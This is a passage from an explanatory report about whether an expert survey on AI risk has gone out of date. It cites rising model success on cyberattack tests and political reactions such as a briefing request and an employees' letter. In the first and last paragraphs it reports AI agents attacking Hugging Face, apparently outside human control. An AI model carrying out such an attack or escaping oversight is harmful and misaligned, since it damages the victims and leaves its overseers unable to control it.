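Answers about what AI can do go out of date fastest. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models OpenAI was running when the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By the time the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November, Sol was the model that failed every attempt at Zero Energy. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the median time for a successful attack fell by 64 percent and the cost by 61 percent.

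A specialist who said in May that AI agents could find software flaws by themselves was right, and the evidence for that was stronger by December. But a specialist who thought good basic security would hold off AI-assisted attackers was relying on evidence that no longer applies to the best models. The survey cannot show how many of the 42 cyber specialists would change their answers.

Opinions about risk may have shifted for political as well as technical reasons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that a House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that development could outpace people's ability to control it. People who follow AI policy for a living would have noticed these events. Some probably became more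 worried about losing control, while others may have been reassured by how quickly the attack came to light.

Answers about principles should go out of date more slowly. A respondent who thinks a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons has no reason to change that view because a model got better at hacking. The laboratory trial and the automation-bias experiment came before the survey, so they cannot make its answers outdated, though respondents may not have known of them.

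Asking the same 111 people again would be the best way to find out what has changed, since a new sample might differ only because different people replied. IST could also describe the Hugging Face attack in the new questionnaire and ask whether it counts as AI operating outside human control. The answers would show what respondents mean by the phrase, which is unclear from the original 33 percent figure.
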